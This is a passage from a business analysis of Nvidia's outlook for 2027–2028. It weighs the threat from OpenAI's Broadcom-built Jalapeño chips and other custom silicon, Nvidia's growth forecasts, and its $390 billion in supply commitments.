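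### Why 2028 could be different

Nvidia earned its 2026 revenue before OpenAI had more than a few Jalapeño systems, and Broadcom's Hock Tan didn't expect full production until early 2028, according to eWeek. Customers had few alternatives to Nvidia's GPUs in 2026, so strong sales that year don't show how much they will buy once OpenAI, Google and others have millions more chips of their own.

Nvidia's forecast for fiscal 2028 is better evidence about 2027. Kress raised expected growth from 70% to 75% in November, after Nvidia had seen Jalapeño's benchmarks. She said the forecast accounted for whether data centers would be ready and whether customers could finance their orders. But the forecast period ends in January 2028, about when OpenAI expects to start receiving its chips in large numbers.

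OpenAI plans to add more than 5 gigawatts of its own chips in 2028. At $40 billion per gigawatt, the equivalent Nvidia hardware would cost at least $200 billion, more than a quarter of Nvidia's expected revenue for fiscal 2028. All of Broadcom's customers together plan 20 gigawatts, which would cost $800 billion in Nvidia hardware, more than Nvidia's expected revenue for the whole year. These customers would never have bought that many GPUs at Nvidia's prices, and they may not finish all 20 gigawatts on time. But if the market stopped growing just as they installed their own chips, Nvidia could lose sales as well as market share.

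OpenAI's second chip will have to compete with newer Nvidia products, as Nvidia plans to release Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and its next generation, Feynman, in 2028.

Nvidia has promised to buy $390 billion of supplies. Its direct costs in fiscal 2028 would be about $208 billion at expected revenue and a 72% gross margin, so these commitments would cover nearly two years of costs at that rate. They help Nvidia deliver more hardware than its competitors while parts are scarce. But if customers bought fewer GPUs in 2028, Nvidia would still have to pay for many of those parts, which would give it a strong reason to cut prices.
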